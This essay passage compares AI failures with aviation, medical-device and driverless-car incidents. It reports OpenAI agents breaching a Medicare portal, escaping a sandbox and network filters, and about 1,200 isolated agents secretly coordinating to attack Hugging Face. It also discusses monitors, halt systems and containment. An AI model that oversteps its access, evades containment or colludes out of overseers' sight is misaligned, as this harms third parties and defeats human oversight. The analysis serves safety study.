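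OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

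OpenAI plans to guard against the worst dangers in advance rather than discover them through failures. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model whose abilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If the abilities reach a "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development.

### The argument that some failures allow no second attempt

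Critics doubt that early releases will reveal the worst faults in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. When an AI too weak to escape human control fails, people can correct it.
2. When an AI strong enough to escape fails, the damage may be irreversible, and might kill everyone.
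3. All the experience developers have before that point comes from weaker systems.
4. Their methods must therefore work the first time on a kind of system they have never tried them on.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) adds that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to learn from. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, investigators could read the flight recorders and regulators could ground the fleet.

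The two sides disagree mainly about how much developers can learn from weaker models. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 successive models carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 18%. If the lessons from each model halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 2%. If each model's greater abilities also double the risk, the two effects cancel and the total stays at 18%. A lack of early disasters would hardly help to distinguish these cases, because the chance that the first five models cause no disaster is 98% if the risk halves each time and 95% if it stays constant.

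OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible risks. The long-running model partly supports each side. Staff caught a new kind of misbehaviour before it did much harm, as the defenders predict. But the model's predecessors had stopped instead of misbehaving this way, and the existing tests had missed the new behaviour.

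No one can settle this by observation before such a failure happens, but the five conditions can be checked directly for the systems in use today.

### Medical software that changes by an approved plan

A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans learns from examples, so its manufacturer can improve it by training it on more scans. Normally the FDA has to review any significant change to such a device, which discourages frequent updates. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. Once the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

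- A description of the changes, such as retraining the program to read images from a new make of scanner.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing each update, including the results a new version has to achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

A version that does not achieve the required results must not go to hospitals. A change outside the plan, such as using the program for a new purpose, generally requires a new application.

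Manufacturers can therefore release often, while most failures happen on stored scans, where they hurt nobody. This protects patients only from failures the test can detect. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs to test the software on 59 scans that show bleeding, and the software must catch all of them. Suppose 2% of patients have had earlier brain surgery that makes their scans look unusual. A random collection would need about 3,000 scans with bleeding to include 59 from these patients. With a smaller collection, a new version could get worse for them without anyone noticing, even if it improved on average.

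Faults in AI devices do reach hospitals. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been subject to a total of 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study shows that even reviewed devices need monitoring once they are in use, though it did not test whether change plans help.

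How much harm the program can do by missing a case of bleeding depends on how the hospital uses it. If doctors read every scan and the program only moves urgent ones up the queue, a patient whose bleeding it misses waits as long as everyone did before. If doctors stop reading the scans that the program calls normal, the same miss could kill someone, and the hospital might not connect the death with the program.

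### A driverless-car recall

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 someone filmed a driverless Waymo car going round a stopped bus in Atlanta, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars passing illegally 19 times between the start of the school year in August and late November. In one case a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, but nobody was hurt.

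Waymo had updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, before filing the recall in December. Airlines waited far longer for the new MCAS. But Waymo's update did not fully fix the problem. According to the school district, five of the 19 passes came after Waymo said it had updated the software to deal with the problem, and the cameras recorded more after the recall. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own inquiry.

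The district's police said that 98% of people who receive one such violation never receive another. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is a little unfair, because the same software drives every car in its fleet and encounters far more buses than any person does. Sharing software also makes the repair more important, because a fault that the update misses remains in thousands of cars at once.

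The small failures were informative because passing a stopped bus is the same error that would kill a child who stepped out. Waymo could have made better use of the warning by agreeing to the district's request to keep its cars away from schools while children were getting on and off buses, but it declined. The restriction would have limited the harm while the company fixed the problem. The US Navy imposed a similar restriction after losing the *Thresher*, when it limited how deep its submarines could dive.

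Waymo's overall record looks good. By its own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But a fault that appears only beside a stopped bus is hard to detect from an average over millions of miles, so a city could reasonably welcome the cars and still insist that they stay away from school buses until the repair works.

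### An agent's breach that took weeks to find

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent running inside the company without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from documents released in parliament.

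| Date | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 54 | By this date OpenAI had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirmed the vulnerability |
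| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office had been told |

The public learned of the breach a few days later. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything, so the harm appears to have been small. But nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 days, so nobody could act to limit the harm, and OpenAI then knew for another 29 days before the agency did.

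A larger breach followed in July, during an internal test of hacking ability. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and added new monitoring, which increases the computing cost of the work it covers by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

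The model that posted to GitHub had already shown the same problem on a small scale when it broke out of a sandbox to finish its task. OpenAI learned from that failure and strengthened the safeguards around that model, but it had not applied the lesson everywhere it was needed. The agents in the hacking test got out by another route, through a service that supplied software components.

### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

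On 20 September an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

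OpenAI has since built a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself goes down, which makes it fail-safe. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the halt works whether or not a researcher's own program includes a stop function. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks had the same advantage, because they did not depend on the software they guarded against.

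The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the run. In September, an immediate decision would have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours, but the agent had already reached the chatbot. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. The halt would have made no difference to the Medicare breach, because nobody knew about the breach at the time.

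Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen them and used the method in a series of record-setting entries. That did no damage, but a stolen password or a description of a weapon would spread in the same way.

### Containment and safety cases

Developers therefore have to rely mainly on containment until a model is known to be safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. During research, OpenAI trains models without internet access behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. After a safety review, employees can use a model on real work, where it can reach the internet, Slack and the company's source code. Another review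 comes before public release.

OpenAI says that it cannot yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research. The move to internal use therefore needs the most care, because the model is less isolated and the company depends more on how it behaves. OpenAI tests this behaviour, but the earlier tests missed the problem with the long-running model.

OpenAI also wants a safety case for each major training run, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

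The September escape showed that a safety case can be useful even when one of its assumptions is false. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). That was false, but the company had also assumed, correctly, that its monitor would detect an agent that got through. Boeing's safety case for MCAS had no such backup, because it relied entirely on the pilots' response.

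Closing a gap in the network does not stop a model from looking for others. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and publishing what it found. But he distinguished between reducing the number of incidents and correcting a model that will break its restrictions whenever it can to finish a task. AECL had the same difficulty with the Therac-25, where removing one fault left others in place. OpenAI seems to accept this distinction, since it abandoned the model that escaped in September and planned to train a new one with further improvements.

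### Lessons for AI from the 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organisations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They argue that competition, past success, poor internal communication and weak outside oversight can lead careful people to accept growing risks. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Barkett and colleagues' comparison of AI companies with Boeing is most convincing on oversight. Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work, and AI companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Barkett and colleagues want the power to halt a release to belong to people who are independent of those who want to ship it. They would also require positive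 evidence of safety before each new stage, which the FAA lacked in December 2018.

They are wrong to say that the pilots on both flights could not override MCAS. The crew of flight 302 switched it off but then could not move the trim wheel by hand. Stopping an AI system may likewise leave people with damage they cannot repair in time.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting towards disaster, but they propose a test. A company is probably learning if its safety rules change in response to new safety information, and probably drifting if they loosen when competitors move ahead. OpenAI's changes since July look like learning by this test, but they cover a few months at one company, and a company can learn too late, as Boeing did when it improved MCAS after people had died.

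The comparison also has technical limits. MCAS had one narrow function and followed fixed rules, so engineers could write down what it must never do and check every sequence of events against that limit. Nobody can write a complete specification for a general AI model, and retraining it to correct one behaviour may change others, so each update weakens earlier safety evidence more than it would for a program like MCAS. An AI agent may also try one safeguard after another until it finds a gap, which a faulty sensor cannot do. Engineers therefore cannot simply multiply the failure rates of several layers when the same agent is testing all of them.

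Unlike an aircraft in flight, a research AI model can be switched off at any moment without endangering anyone, so the company running it can stop it on weak evidence of a problem.

### Whether adaptive learning would have saved MCAS

In *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, Tallam (2025) criticises MCAS for relying on a single sensor and for having "No Adaptive Learning", and recommends real-time corrective learning for AI in critical systems. The criticism of the sensor is right, but learning in flight would probably have made MCAS harder to trust without making it safer.

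A program can only learn from the information it receives. On Lion Air flight 610, the angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high however far MCAS moved the stabilizer. A version of MCAS that learned from that reading might have learned to push the nose down harder. It could instead have learned to stop from the pilots, who countered it more than 20 times. But a fixed rule that lets MCAS act only once prevents the repeated pushing from the first flight.

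The main obstacle is that learning by trial and error requires errors, and a single error on an airliner can kill everyone on board. Boeing could have trained the program in a simulator instead, but the program would have learned to handle a false sensor reading only if engineers had thought to include one. If they had thought of it, they could have had the program compare the two sensors, as Boeing's eventual correction did without any learning.

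Tallam is right that MCAS needed better feedback, but feedback is different from learning. A thermostat uses feedback when it switches off the heating in a warm room, but its rule never changes. Engineers can analyse a fixed rule before release. If a rule can change during a flight, they would have to show that every version it might become is safe.

### Which uses of AI can fail fast

The same AI model can draft a letter for one customer and run commands on a server for another, so it makes little sense to call the model itself safety-critical. The table has a separate assessment for each use.

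| Condition | Drafting, with a person checking | Scan reading under an approved plan | Driverless cars | Agents with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded harm | Yes | Only if doctors still read every scan | No | No |
| Prompt detection | Yes, if the reader knows the subject | In tests before release; less surely in hospitals | For crashes, but less surely for near misses | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes after weeks |
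| Timely recovery | Yes; delete the draft | Yes, if a doctor catches the miss in time | Not in the last second before a crash | The agent can be stopped, but leaked data cannot be recalled |
| Effective repair | Usually not urgent | Yes, as far as the tests cover the patients | Fast, but incomplete in the school-bus case | Good for known gaps, doubtful for the model's behaviour |
| Informative small failures | Yes | Yes, when the errors are missed diagnoses | Yes, when the cars report near misses | Yes, if the company applies the lesson to all its agents |

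Most everyday uses of AI resemble the first column, and a company that applied aviation's rules to them would waste much effort. But the checks in that column can disappear even if the software stays the same. For example, if an office lets the program send letters that no one has read, a wrong figure can reach a thousand customers before the first one complains.
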